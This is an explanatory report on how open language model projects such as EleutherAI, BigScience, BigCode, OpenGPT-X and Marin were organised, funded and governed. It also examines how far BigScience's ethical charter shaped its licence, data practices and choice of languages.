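# Multi-institution open model projects and what they show about collaborative AI safety research

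## The projects and how they are organised

In a multi-institution open model project, people from many organisations build an AI language model together and publish what they make. The best-known projects began in 2020 or later, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that outsiders could use only through the company's own service. Volunteers, companies, universities and public computing centres set out to train comparable models that anyone could download and study. They left a detailed record of what happens when separate organisations try to build something large together, which is now relevant to proposals that rival AI companies, or rival governments, pool part of their safety research.

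### How a language model is made

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. It consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the process that sets them. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so it gets better at predicting what comes next. They measure this training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

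*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes post-training broadly as everything developers do to a model after the first pass over its training text. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods, which include training on instructions paired with good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and adding filters against harmful output. Throughout, developers evaluate the model by scoring its answers to fixed sets of test questions, known as benchmarks.

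Projects differ in how much they publish. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so outsiders can repeat the training or trace odd behaviour back to the text that caused it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) classes Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight and EleutherAI's Pythia as fully open. Most releases called "open" are only open-weight. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which supplies the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are available only through their developer's service or its partners.

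AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, and the term has a broad and a narrow sense. The broad sense includes work on toxic output, leaked personal data, insecure code and deliberate misuse. The narrow sense, technical alignment, concerns whether a model does what its developers intend, including the worry that a very capable future system might not, with catastrophic results. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) made this distinction in *EleutherAI* when they compared their own group with BigScience and LAION. BigScience had released its models under a licence that forbids certain uses, and LAION had published a detector for sexual images, but neither paid much attention to alignment.

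It makes sense to count both kinds of safety research. BigScience and BigCode did very little if the term covers only alignment, but using only the wide definition would hide that. Licences and consent procedures are safety measures, and downloadable models are material for other people's studies. Both should be kept separate from research, because they can be valuable without adding to what is known about how models behave.

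### EleutherAI, BigScience and BigCode

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on Discord, a chat platform, and its first goal was a public replication of GPT-3. According to Phang and colleagues, the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They wanted such a model to be open to scrutiny so that its dangers would not stay hidden inside a company. Anyone could join, there was no formal membership, and visitors could read almost every channel. Someone with an idea would typically run the first experiments alone, recruit volunteers once the idea gained momentum, and then ask for some of the group's computing power.

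EleutherAI's replication of GPT-3 never reached the original's size. The models grew from GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters) to GPT-J (6 billion) and then GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. Each was still the largest publicly available English model of its type when it came out. Other developers also widely used two by-products of the project: The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of pre-training text, and the LM Evaluation Harness, software that runs the same benchmarks on different models.

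About two and a half years in, the volunteers turned the server into a non-profit research institute. EleutherAI explained in a retrospective that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job. By then, more than twenty regulars had moved to full-time research. Other organisations were now releasing large models, so the institute could shift its focus to the questions it had wanted them for, including alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network). Pythia, a suite of models in graded sizes released in April 2023, was built for this research.

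BigScience grew out of talks that began in late 2020 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, and the French public bodies behind the national supercomputer Jean Zay. The machine had close to 2,700 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that the talks quickly settled on training a model with on the order of 100 billion parameters. Most models of that size were private, and neither the wider research community nor the people most exposed to harm had any oversight of them.

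The project began in January 2021 with a request for computing time and ended in May 2022 with a workshop at a computational linguistics conference. Participants split into working groups, each responsible for one topic and organised by chairs. Ten initial proposals grew into thirty groups. Some chose the model's design or handled the engineering on the Jean Zay supercomputer, others found and prepared data, and lawyers and philosophers worked on an ethical charter and a licence. A few groups pursued separate topics, such as biomedical data and historical texts, and the organisers encouraged work that did not contribute to the final model.

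BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. The model has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and was trained on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte text dataset covering 59 natural and programming languages. BigScience therefore reached the scale that EleutherAI had aimed for and missed, although a model as large as GPT-3 is not necessarily as good.

BigCode took BigScience as its template. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow, a business software company, approached Wolf to propose a similar collaboration on models that write code. Their companies signed a research agreement and announced the project on 26 September 2022. The technical goal was to match Codex, a code model that OpenAI offered as a service but had not released. BigCode was more restrictive about who could join than EleutherAI, since applicants needed a professional research background and time to commit.

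ServiceNow staff had already spent months gathering public code from GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. The resulting dataset, The Stack, appeared in October 2022 with more than 3 terabytes of code under licences that allow nearly free reuse. By December it had grown to 6.4 terabytes in 358 programming languages. SantaCoder, a trial model with 1.1 billion parameters, came out that same month. StarCoder, which has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, followed on 4 May 2023. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) report in *The BigCode Project Governance Card* that StarCoder matched or beat OpenAI's Codex service on various coding benchmarks. They add that nobody outside OpenAI could be sure the service ran the model described in OpenAI's paper.

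Several other projects serve as points of comparison:

- Aya, started by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, recruited speakers around the world to build data and models for 101 languages.
- Masakhane is a grassroots community that creates datasets for African languages and mentors new researchers.
- OpenGPT-X joined ten German organisations under a grant and produced Teuken-7B, part of an effort to cover all 24 official EU languages.
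- LAION publishes very large image datasets and, as of 2022, did much of its research on a private server before showing it to the public.
- Marin, hosted by the non-profit Open Athena, calls itself an "open lab" and posts its experiments while they are still running; its largest model, with 535 billion parameters, finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, according to Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*.
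- Apertus is a fully open model from the Swiss AI initiative, which trained it at the country's national supercomputing centre.

### Five organisational models

Linåker and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such projects, interviewing 17 developers from 14 projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes each. They began with the 250 most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face that met a threshold for reuse by other developers. That list had no community-built models, so they added projects they already knew of, including EleutherAI and BigScience. One researcher sorted each transcript by theme and a second checked the result. Few new themes were appearing by the tenth interview, but the researchers continued to seventeen to cover a wider range of projects.

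The projects can be sorted into five types. In a company-led project such as Meta's Llama, one firm develops the model internally, and most outsiders get involved only after release. A single research institute can also lead a project, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo models. In a consortium, several institutes work together, usually under a grant or contract that fixes what each must deliver. OpenGPT-X is the clearest example. The other two types are grassroots projects, which volunteers join as individuals, and they differ in who sponsors them. EleutherAI's sponsor is a non-profit, while BigScience's was a company, Hugging Face.

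Real projects fit these categories only loosely. The study classifies Aya under non-profit sponsorship in one place and company sponsorship in another, which is understandable because its sponsor is the non-profit arm of a start-up. The categories describe who hosts a project at a given time, and that can change, as it did when EleutherAI went from a chat group to an institute with paid staff. BigCode was not in the sample. It looks most like a grassroots project with a company sponsor, but it had two sponsors with a contract between them, which also makes it somewhat like a consortium.

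Consortia matter most for pooling, because an agreement between rival companies to share safety work would probably resemble one, with named members and written obligations. But the fullest records come from grassroots projects, whose volunteers could leave whenever they liked and, at least as volunteers, had no competing product to protect. BigCode's two-company agreement is a closer match, but ServiceNow and Hugging Face were hardly rivals like the frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models.

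Linåker and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees misremember and tend to present their own collaborations favourably, and that their sample leans towards successful, well-known projects. Failed collaborations, which might show more about what goes wrong, are mostly absent. Coverage of each project is also thin, with only one interviewee from BigScience, which had over a thousand participants. The researchers asked the interviewees to check the results, which should catch factual errors but does less to correct flattering accounts. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, and another helped write BigCode's governance card.

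Participants wrote much of the remaining record, so it has the same problem in a stronger form. Wolf helped write the BigScience case study, de Vries helped write the BigCode card, and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face contributed to both. Phang and colleagues were describing their own group. The dates, dataset sizes and model releases in these accounts are easy to trust because anyone can check the public files. Their explanations of why a project succeeded deserve more caution. The groups' remarks about one another help a little. For example, Phang and colleagues point out that BigScience held its discussions in an invitation-only workspace. But such remarks come from people with a competing idea of how to run a project.

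### Open and closed models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open-weight models on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. As of 3 December 2026, a closed model had reached the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days earlier, and that of Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, 177 days earlier. Companies may have had unreleased models at those levels sooner, so the true gap could be larger.

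Other measurements give similar results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October for cyber capabilities, which are important for safety. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February.

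However, companies built all of these open-weight leaders, and the collaborative, fully open projects are further behind. Feuer places Marin's Snowball, a 67-billion-parameter model released in October 2026, nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size, which themselves trail the closed frontier. Post-training is especially hard for open projects. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Frontier developers have better software for this than anything publicly available, and very little high-quality data for it is public. Some young AI companies get around this by buying private datasets and hiring large engineering teams, but one open lab with non-profit funding chose not to.

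## Who supplies the resources and who decides

Money and computing power limit what an open project can train. They also affect who runs it, because somebody has to apply for computing time, pay the staff and answer to the funder. This is clearest in BigScience, where more than a thousand people signed up but could get access to the supercomputer only through one company.

### BigScience and the Jean Zay grant

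Thomas Wolf first discussed BigScience with Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the public body that provided the Jean Zay supercomputer, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the centre that runs it. Researchers from French universities and other companies soon joined them. In February 2021 the group applied for 5 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor), according to BigScience's *Early 2021*. Training BLOOM took about 1.08 million GPU hours over three and a half months, according to GENCI, or roughly a fifth of the request.

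According to BigScience's *Short history*, the founders opened the project to researchers from other countries only after submitting the application. Every later experiment on Jean Zay had to stay within that application's scope. The hundreds of people who joined afterwards could therefore debate languages, data and model design, but only within a plan that a much smaller French group had already written. The plan was permissive, however. Akiki and colleagues describe openness, inclusion and responsibility as its driving values, and the founders wanted newcomers to help define the model.

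Very few participants could use the Jean Zay computer. According to BigScience's *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage*, only named individuals could log in, from a fixed internet address in France, after a government background check that could take months and allowed no appeal. Hugging Face had filed the project, so any extension of access needed approval from the computing centre's staff. Everyone else could run smaller experiments on their own servers, or on cloud credits if the organisers could get them. The organisers wanted to save most of the Jean Zay time for the final training run.

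Restrictions like these are normal for a national supercomputer, but they gave Hugging Face a job that no other participant could do. Linåker and colleagues report that only Hugging Face dealt with the centre's administrators. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on BigScience full time, and Wolf, as its chief scientific officer, had the final say. It is unclear how often he used this authority, but such authority can influence a discussion even when nobody invokes it, if everyone knows it exists.

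The formal rules gave volunteers even less power than the word "consensus" might suggest. BigScience's *Organization*, which dates from when the project had about 260 participants, made Wolf general chair and put all 260 on a scientific steering committee, which could give non-binding advice on anything. A second committee, representing the institutions around Jean Zay, could veto how the project used the computer and what data passed through it by a two-thirds vote.

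CNRS and GENCI have described the partnership slightly differently. *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, from CNRS, the French national research organisation, describes BigScience as a project that Hugging Face launched with public support. In GENCI's announcement, Philippe Lavocat, who headed GENCI, credited BigScience's success largely to an extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer that went into service in early 2022. Both descriptions are fair, since Hugging Face supplied the organisers and much of the engineering, and the French state supplied a machine that the company would otherwise have had to rent.

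### Consensus with a deadline

Within these limits, the working groups made decisions by consensus. Before going ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Chairs held a call every two weeks and warned other groups when a decision concerned them. Participants could read almost all the working documents and settled many technical questions in discussions on GitHub. As the number of groups rose from ten to thirty, more and more decisions involved several of them.

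BigScience expected chairs to produce a bare-bones version of their group's work themselves if nobody else was active, which kept the project from depending entirely on volunteers. For the dataset groups, that meant falling back on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Groups did much of their work by consensus, but they didn't choose their chairs that way. People could nominate themselves, existing chairs had a say over additional ones, and the organisation group voted if a choice was necessary. Wolf could ask a chair to step down. BigScience warned volunteers that there would be "a certain degree of arbitrariness" because the project's success mattered more than any one person's wish to lead.

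Time was the bigger problem, because the training run had a fixed slot on Jean Zay and the dataset had to be ready for it. Ideally, the data groups would have agreed on rules for handling text, then looked for sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and finally used the analysis to improve the rules. Instead, they did as many of these steps as they could at the same time, with mixed success. The people writing the data rules lost influence without anyone having to overrule them, because the search for data could not wait until they had finished.

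When a deadline approached and the groups had not finished or agreed, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved what it did without them. Hugging Face staff helped write that account and may have been generous to the company, but they also had good reason to present the project as a community that ran itself. The account is easier to believe because it weakens that picture. Finishing late work is different from overruling a committee, but whoever does it makes many small choices that nobody has time to discuss.

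In a survey at the end of the project, volunteers mostly suggested a bit more direction, earlier entry and more funding for next time. Only 24 people replied, though, and the most disappointed had probably left by then.

### Working without a legal entity

BigScience never became a legal entity, though the idea came up several times. A legal entity might have raised money and hired staff, but the organisers stayed informal, partly because the paperwork would have taken too long for a project that lasted about a year and a half.

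This made it easy for individuals to join. A researcher at a technology company could take part without much oversight from the employer, whereas joining an established consortium would have required formal approval from several levels of management. Akiki and colleagues thought that this requirement might have greatly reduced enthusiasm.

The same informality made joining more complicated for companies whose legal departments had a strong say in what employees did, because BigScience had no legal entity. BigScience also had no way to pay contributors or to cover costs other than computing, such as licence fees. People contributed because they believed in the project or hoped to gain skills, contacts, co-authorship or a job, and they fitted the work around their other deadlines. All this made BigScience more dependent on Hugging Face, which had paid staff.

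It also limits how far others can copy the arrangement. A company risks very little by letting its staff spend evenings on an open multilingual model, but frontier developers that share safety findings about unreleased models would risk exposing trade secrets. Their lawyers would almost certainly want a contract.

### BigCode's two companies

BigCode began with a contract between ServiceNow and Hugging Face. It covered the training data, the type of model, the tests for evaluating it, and the terms on which the two companies would invite other researchers. Those researchers still joined as community members. They were not asked to negotiate, but they had to follow a code of conduct and learn how the project handled intellectual property.

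The companies could also spend money in their own names. Hughes and colleagues report that Hugging Face paid crowd workers $39,000 to label data, which helped the project find private information in its code. ServiceNow spent about $6,000 on the venue for a community meeting. These are small sums for an AI project, but BigScience had no budget for either kind of expense.

ServiceNow and Hugging Face each owned or controlled large computing clusters. SantaCoder, the trial model, was trained on 96 of ServiceNow's processors. At the launch, the plan was to train the full-size model, StarCoder, there too, but it was instead trained on 512 more powerful processors at Hugging Face. BigCode therefore had a second place to do its main training run, which BigScience did not. Two suppliers can also check each other's attempts to change the project's direction, because neither depends on the other for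 everything.

The community tried to settle disagreements first. If it couldn't, the lead of the relevant working group held a discussion, and the steering committee broke the tie only as a last resort. Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face co-led the committee, with a core team from both companies. The committee also managed the research strategy and publication goals, and it had to approve any new working group. The two companies decided what work the project would do, though outside contributors had plenty of freedom in how they did it.

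BigCode's arrangement was more explicit than BigScience's. A volunteer who disliked a decision could check the governance documents to see who had final authority. At BigScience, a newcomer would have had to work out that the general chair, the company's chief scientific officer and the main contact for the computing grant were the same person.

### EleutherAI's funders and its change to a non-profit

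EleutherAI had no host institution for its first two and a half years, so its plans depended on whoever lent it computers. It relied mainly on a Google programme that gives researchers free use of the company's AI chips and expects them to publish the results. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied processors in exchange for models that its customers could use. Both conditions suited EleutherAI, which already wanted to release everything.

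EleutherAI received computing power on friendly terms, but LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023) reports that it sometimes had to abandon plans because its cloud providers were fickle. It gave up on a model the size of GPT-3 for a mix of technical and funding reasons. The volunteers could decide what to train, but only within the limits of what their donors provided.

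When EleutherAI became a non-profit in early 2023, most of its named funders were companies. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists them as Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, the cloud company Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Phang and colleagues had already thanked CoreWeave, Lambda, Stability AI and Friedman for money or computing the year before, but the group now had an organisation to receive the money and employ people. Shivanshu Purohit, one of the institute's leaders, told The NonProfit Times that forming a non-profit had allowed the group to accept funding from Hugging Face and Stability AI. BigScience could also have used such a body, but EleutherAI had no end date, so it had time to set one up.

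The leadership changed at about the same time. Two of the three founders, Connor Leahy and Sid Black, had left to run Conjecture, an alignment research organisation, and Leahy handed full control to colleagues. According to EleutherAI, Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Purohit would now run the institute, with guidance from a board that included Leahy. The board could, at least in principle, hold the leaders to account, whereas leadership had previously relied on trust between people who knew each other from a chat server.

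Companies that pay for AI research could influence what it investigates. Biderman responded to this concern in 2023 by saying that EleutherAI did not build models at the request of businesses, and that having several sponsors made it more independent than having one. This defence is reasonable, but having several sponsors helps less if they want similar things. Hugging Face hosts open models, Stability AI was releasing its own, and CoreWeave and Lambda rent out the processors that run them. All four sponsors stood to gain from the spread of open models. A study that made such models look dangerous would have been awkward for them, but there is no sign that any of them interfered.

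By 2025, two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, were also supporting the institute, whose annual budget was under $3 million. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that Biderman had turned down a prominent venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. Accepting would have changed whom the leaders answered to. Refusing also made it harder to keep staff, whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others hired away at three or four times their old pay.

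Public computing has been another source of support. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Biderman described a grant to use the US government's largest supercomputer, which EleutherAI shared with LAION and the Canadian research institute Mila. Biderman called it the only major grant on that machine for research to advance AI, and urged the senators to fund more. The American labs that train the largest models have their own computers, so a non-profit that wants to work at a similar scale often has to ask those companies' suppliers or a government for computing resources.

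EleutherAI has distributed more than $1 million to community projects, according to its *Building the Global Research Community*, and now offers other groups computing, grants and fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered non-profit receives and manages money for a group that has no legal status of its own. This could give a project like BigScience an option between staying informal and founding a new organisation, because volunteers could still join as individuals while the sponsor signed contracts and paid bills.

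Decision-making at EleutherAI depends on what is at stake. Staff take suggestions but make the final decisions on two widely used pieces of software, the GPT-NeoX training library and the LM Evaluation Harness. An EleutherAI interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that dozens of users rely on the first in their live systems and thousands on the second, so a careless change could break many people's work. Volunteers organise other projects themselves in dedicated chat channels. If someone proposes an official project that no employee has time for, staff may ask that person to lead it.

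EleutherAI remains a small institute. As of December 2026, it lists 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. There is little distinction between the two groups on its chat server.

### OpenGPT-X and Marin

In OpenGPT-X, the partners settled most questions of authority before they started work. The project grew out of a grant proposal in 2021, when researchers at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Fraunhofer led the ten partners, which included companies, universities and research centres. The grant agreement divided the project into work packages for computing infrastructure, data filtering, training and evaluation, and assigned each partner a role. The technical university in Dresden, for example, handled evaluation and the procedures for saving copies of the model during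 training.

A contract like this solves several of BigScience's problems. Each partner knows what it has to deliver, the grant can pay people, and a company's lawyers have a document to review. But a good idea may not fit anyone's work package, and Linåker and colleagues warn that complex partner agreements can easily stifle openness in publicly funded projects. Still, an interviewee from AI Singapore, where most outside contributions need a formal agreement, said that many partners did far more than they had signed up for.

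The National Library of Norway has run joint projects with organisations that compete with one another. Another interviewee, from the library, attributed this to its being neutral and unable to favour any of them, and to shared funding from sources such as the Norwegian Research Council. This is one person's account, and the competitors were not racing to build frontier models. But it suggests that a host with no product of its own can bring in organisations that would hesitate to join a competitor's project. Hugging Face could host BigScience because most volunteers did not see it as a threat, whereas OpenAI or Google would have had a harder time doing so.

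Marin relies more on working in public than on a contract. It borrows its methods from open-source software, where a contributor submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and others review it publicly before it is accepted. People can propose experiments and criticise one another's designs in the same way. Linåker and colleagues did not interview anyone from Marin, and there is less independent evidence about its decisions than about those of the older projects.

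Public review is good for catching mistakes and makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result quietly, but it does not by itself determine who gets to use the processors. Even when reviewers agree that several experiments are well designed, someone still has to choose which to run. EleutherAI faces this choice when its volunteers ask for a share of the group's computing.

### The argument over committees

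The EleutherAI interviewee said that running BigScience by committee had taken a great deal of work and time, and thought it was a poor way to govern research. In a large committee, people who need to guide the work of dozens of others stop looking for the best answer and settle for one that nobody strongly objects to.

This criticism deserves to be taken seriously because many EleutherAI members took part in BigScience, and Akiki and colleagues concede much of it. They write that building only a multilingual model would have required far fewer people: some of the modelling groups, the engineers, and enough people to filter an existing collection of web text. Planning became harder as BigScience took on more topics, because some groups could not start until others had finished.

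The founders also wanted lawyers, social scientists and speakers of many languages to have a say in how a large model was made. A small engineering team would have failed at that, however fast it worked. If participation is one of the goals, some of the hours that look wasted to an engineer help to achieve it.

BigScience, which used committees, trained a model larger than GPT-3, while EleutherAI, which had a lighter structure, had to give up on that size. The obvious explanation is BigScience's access to the Jean Zay supercomputer rather than its governance. BigScience also did not rely on committees alone, since a company could step in and that company's chief scientific officer could decide. The project therefore does not prove that consensus works on its own, nor can all of its delays be blamed on consensus.

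Some decisions need broad agreement more than others. A rule about using people's personal data is likely to be better, and more legitimate, if lawyers and the affected communities help write it, but thirty more opinions probably won't do much to improve a choice between two ways of splitting a calculation across processors. EleutherAI makes a similar distinction by keeping central control of its main software but not of its other projects, although it decides based on how many users a mistake would hurt. BigScience tried to limit consensus to people with a stake or relevant expertise, but nearly every topic in the project affected the others, so that could still be a lot of people.

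### An illustration: one dispute in five projects

Suppose training is due to start in two weeks, and a volunteer finds home addresses and phone numbers in much of the data. Cleaning it properly would take a month. The engineers want to start on time, but the privacy experts want to wait. The known rules of each project suggest how this hypothetical dispute would probably go.

At BigScience, the privacy group was responsible for removing personal information from the final data. If some remained, its chairs would raise the problem with the data and engineering groups, and everyone affected would be heard. The training slot on the Jean Zay supercomputer would be difficult to move, and the committee of public institutions could refuse to allow the data on the machine. Hugging Face would most likely assign its own engineers to clean the data. If they could not finish in time, Wolf would have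 to choose between using a smaller dataset, starting late, and accepting the risk of training on personal information.

At BigCode, the working group's lead would try to broker an agreement and, if that failed, pass the dispute to the steering committee. The two companies controlled the processors, so they could postpone the training run if they were willing to leave expensive machines idle or use them for something else. If de Vries and von Werra disagreed, the companies would have to negotiate, because neither ran the project alone.

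At EleutherAI, staff would decide about an official release, while the people running a volunteer project would decide about its model. Anyone who objected to a volunteer project's decision could copy the data, clean it and train a separate model, but they would need computing power and might have to ask EleutherAI for it.

In OpenGPT-X, the first call would go to the partner that filters the data. A month's delay would also hold up the partners handling training and evaluation, so Fraunhofer would need to bring them together and check what their agreement allowed. If the change affected what they had promised to deliver, they might also need the funder's consent. The privacy experts would have a strong position if the grant required clean data, but a weak one if it only set a delivery date.

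At Marin, the volunteer could post the evidence publicly and propose removing the affected text. Other people could check the finding, test how much worse the model would perform without that text, and see the reasons for whatever happened next. The people who control the training run would still decide whether to wait, but everyone who had read the warning would be able to see if they went ahead.

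## Ethical charters

Rules about authority determine who makes the final decision in a dispute like the one over home addresses, but not how that person should weigh privacy against a training slot. BigScience tried to prepare for such questions by writing an ethical charter, a statement of shared values to guide later decisions. BigCode and EleutherAI took other approaches.

### How BigScience wrote its charter

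According to Akiki and colleagues, participants wanted a charter because they knew that large language models could do harm and were willing to make a moral commitment to shared values. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) adds two practical purposes. The charter would give a common starting point to people writing the project's other documents, including the licence and the model card (a public description of a model's intended uses and limits). BigScience also hoped to use it to promote its values among other researchers.

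More than a thousand people from dozens of countries were unlikely to agree on a single moral theory. Virtue ethics starts from good character, deontology from duties and utilitarianism from consequences for well-being, but the drafters thought these main Western traditions were a poor fit because all three work towards one unified definition of values. They chose the Confucian idea of harmony instead, in which conflicting views confront each other and reach a balance without becoming the same. They combined it with value pluralism, the position that several different things are valuable in their own right. Participants could put the values in a different order, but none was supposed to count for less.

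This dismisses Western philosophy too quickly, since plenty of Western philosophers are pluralists. Akiki and colleagues themselves cite a chapter from an Oxford handbook when they introduce pluralism. Pluralism from any tradition also has a drawback, because a charter that doesn't rank its values can't settle a conflict between two of them.

BigScience's drafters divided the charter's values into intrinsic values, which matter for their own sake, and extrinsic values, which are means to something else. They wanted a few lasting commitments and the freedom to change the means. Inclusivity, for example, is intrinsic: people should feel that they are welcome and belong. Interdisciplinarity is extrinsic, because bringing in lawyers, linguists and philosophers is one way to include more people. If BigScience found a better way, it could drop interdisciplinarity and keep inclusivity.

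The work began with a shared document for brainstorming. For months, participants alternated between live meetings every two weeks and written discussion on Slack and in comments on the draft. Akiki and colleagues found the meetings particularly important because people became emotional when they had to define what they cared about. Getting many people involved was also hard, although participation rose once there was a first draft to debate. Specialists in applied ethics and law made the final revision.

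Participants adopted the latest version of the charter through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached people who had no time for ethical discussions, but it left less room for nuance, and answering one is weaker evidence of commitment than taking part in months of argument. Akiki and colleagues don't report how many people answered or what they objected to. The charter gives any member who disagrees with a value the right to object "at appropriate times and places", but gives no further details.

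### What the charter contains

The BigScience charter has five intrinsic values and four extrinsic ones:

| Intrinsic value | What it means in the charter | Extrinsic value that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity | A welcoming process, equal access without discrimination, and a sense of belonging | Interdisciplinarity |
| Diversity | Participants from many countries, fields and kinds of institution | Multilingualism |
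| Reproducibility | Experiments and conclusions that others can reproduce | Transparency |
| Openness | A project that researchers anywhere can join, and open release of results with regard to the risks | Accessibility |
| Responsibility | Individual and collective responsibility for social and environmental effects | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Many scientists, for example, would call reproducibility a means to reliable knowledge rather than an end in itself. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) shows why the distinction matters with the example of an AI system that is completely transparent about collecting all its users' personal data. Being transparent about the collection doesn't by itself make the system good.

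Responsibility is the value in the BigScience charter closest to safety, and the only one with no extrinsic value attached. Under that heading, BigScience promised tools to monitor and reduce its carbon footprint, and a legal guide to help researchers respect privacy and intellectual property. The charter doesn't list safety or privacy as separate values, and it doesn't mention models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. It therefore gave participants little basis for arguing that BigScience should spend more on alignment research.

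The charter's drafters acknowledged that some of the research might not benefit society and that they could not predict every use of what they released, so they referred readers to the licence and model card. They described ethics as an ongoing process and promised to revise the charter when necessary, but the project wound down in mid-2022, which left little time for revisions.

### What the charter affected

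Akiki and colleagues write that the charter "modulated all processes" involved in making BLOOM, its dataset and everything else the project produced. The claim is very broad, and some of the people making it helped write the charter. Openness, inclusion and responsibility also appeared in the founders' earlier application for computing time, so a later decision that fits those values could come from the original plan rather than the charter. Better evidence would be a document from the time that cites the charter, or a choice that is hard to explain without it.

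The model licence shows the clearest sign of the charter's influence. In the licence's preamble, dated 19 May 2022, BigScience (2022) states that the charter and the model cards informed the licence. The charter's promise of open release "taking into account the risks" also fairly summarises the licence, which lets anyone use the model except for a list of forbidden purposes. The people who wrote the licence probably had the charter in mind.

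The evidence linking the charter to specific licence terms is weaker. Pistilli and three colleagues trace the conditions for sharing the model to the value of accessibility, and the forbidden uses to responsibility. But they published a year later, all four worked for Hugging Face, and the company funded the research. *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a page explaining a version of the licence, also links the restrictions to values "informed by its Ethical Charter".

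Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) gave a different account in *Social Context of LLMs*, shortly before the model came out. They wrote that the restrictions drew on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and new regulation such as the EU's draft AI Act. They mentioned the project's values in general terms but did not list the charter as a source. BigScience had first considered a non-commercial licence but dropped the idea because commercial use was hard to define and often had little to do with the risk of harm. Either licence would have been compatible with the charter, so the charter can't have settled the choice. The licence's ban on medical advice would also be hard to derive from the five values.

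The charter had at most an indirect influence on the data agreement, a model contract between owners of text and the organisations that would host it. Jernite, Pai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the data groups wrote a separate list of values, which had to reflect both the project's values and people's rights over their own language. The list includes privacy, consent and a fair share of the benefits, none of which the charter names as a value. They present the agreement as a way to respect these rights but don't trace any of its terms to the charter. The charter's drafters had wanted working groups to adapt its values to their own problems, though, so a separate list isn't a sign of failure.

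The charter had the least visible effect on the choice of languages. Its immediate goal was to cover the world's 20 most spoken languages. BLOOM's training data ended up with 46 natural languages, of which Jernite and colleagues count eight among the most widely spoken. They explain that the project could only include languages whose speakers had enough time to find and check texts. BigScience did follow the charter's call to collaborate with native speakers, but when this conflicted with the target of 20 languages, the availability of volunteers determined which languages were included.

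### What the charter could not do

The charter makes members accountable individually and as a group, but it doesn't specify to whom, or any penalty. This was consistent with how the organisers understood ethics. In the opening part of *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Ilić and colleagues (2022) describe ethics as voluntary and creating only moral obligations, whereas breaking the law brings sanctions. Pistilli and colleagues accept that a charter is not straightforward to enforce on its own and needs a document such as a licence to give it force. They contrast this with business, where an employee who violates the company's charter can expect internal sanctions.

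BigScience's separate code of conduct allowed community leaders to respond to harassment, personal attacks or trolling with a written warning, a ban on contact with the people involved, or a temporary or permanent ban from the project. They could also reject code and other contributions that broke these rules. However, BigScience stated no consequence for a working group that ignored reproducibility or failed to measure its carbon footprint.

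The charter was also little help when good aims conflicted. Members of several groups argued over which kinds of personal information to remove from web text. The tools were imprecise, and deleting too much would have removed numbers and dates the model needed to learn from. Responsibility favoured removing more, but the charter gives no way to weigh that against a less useful model. Jernite and colleagues describe the episode as a test of the consensus process and don't mention that the charter settled anything.

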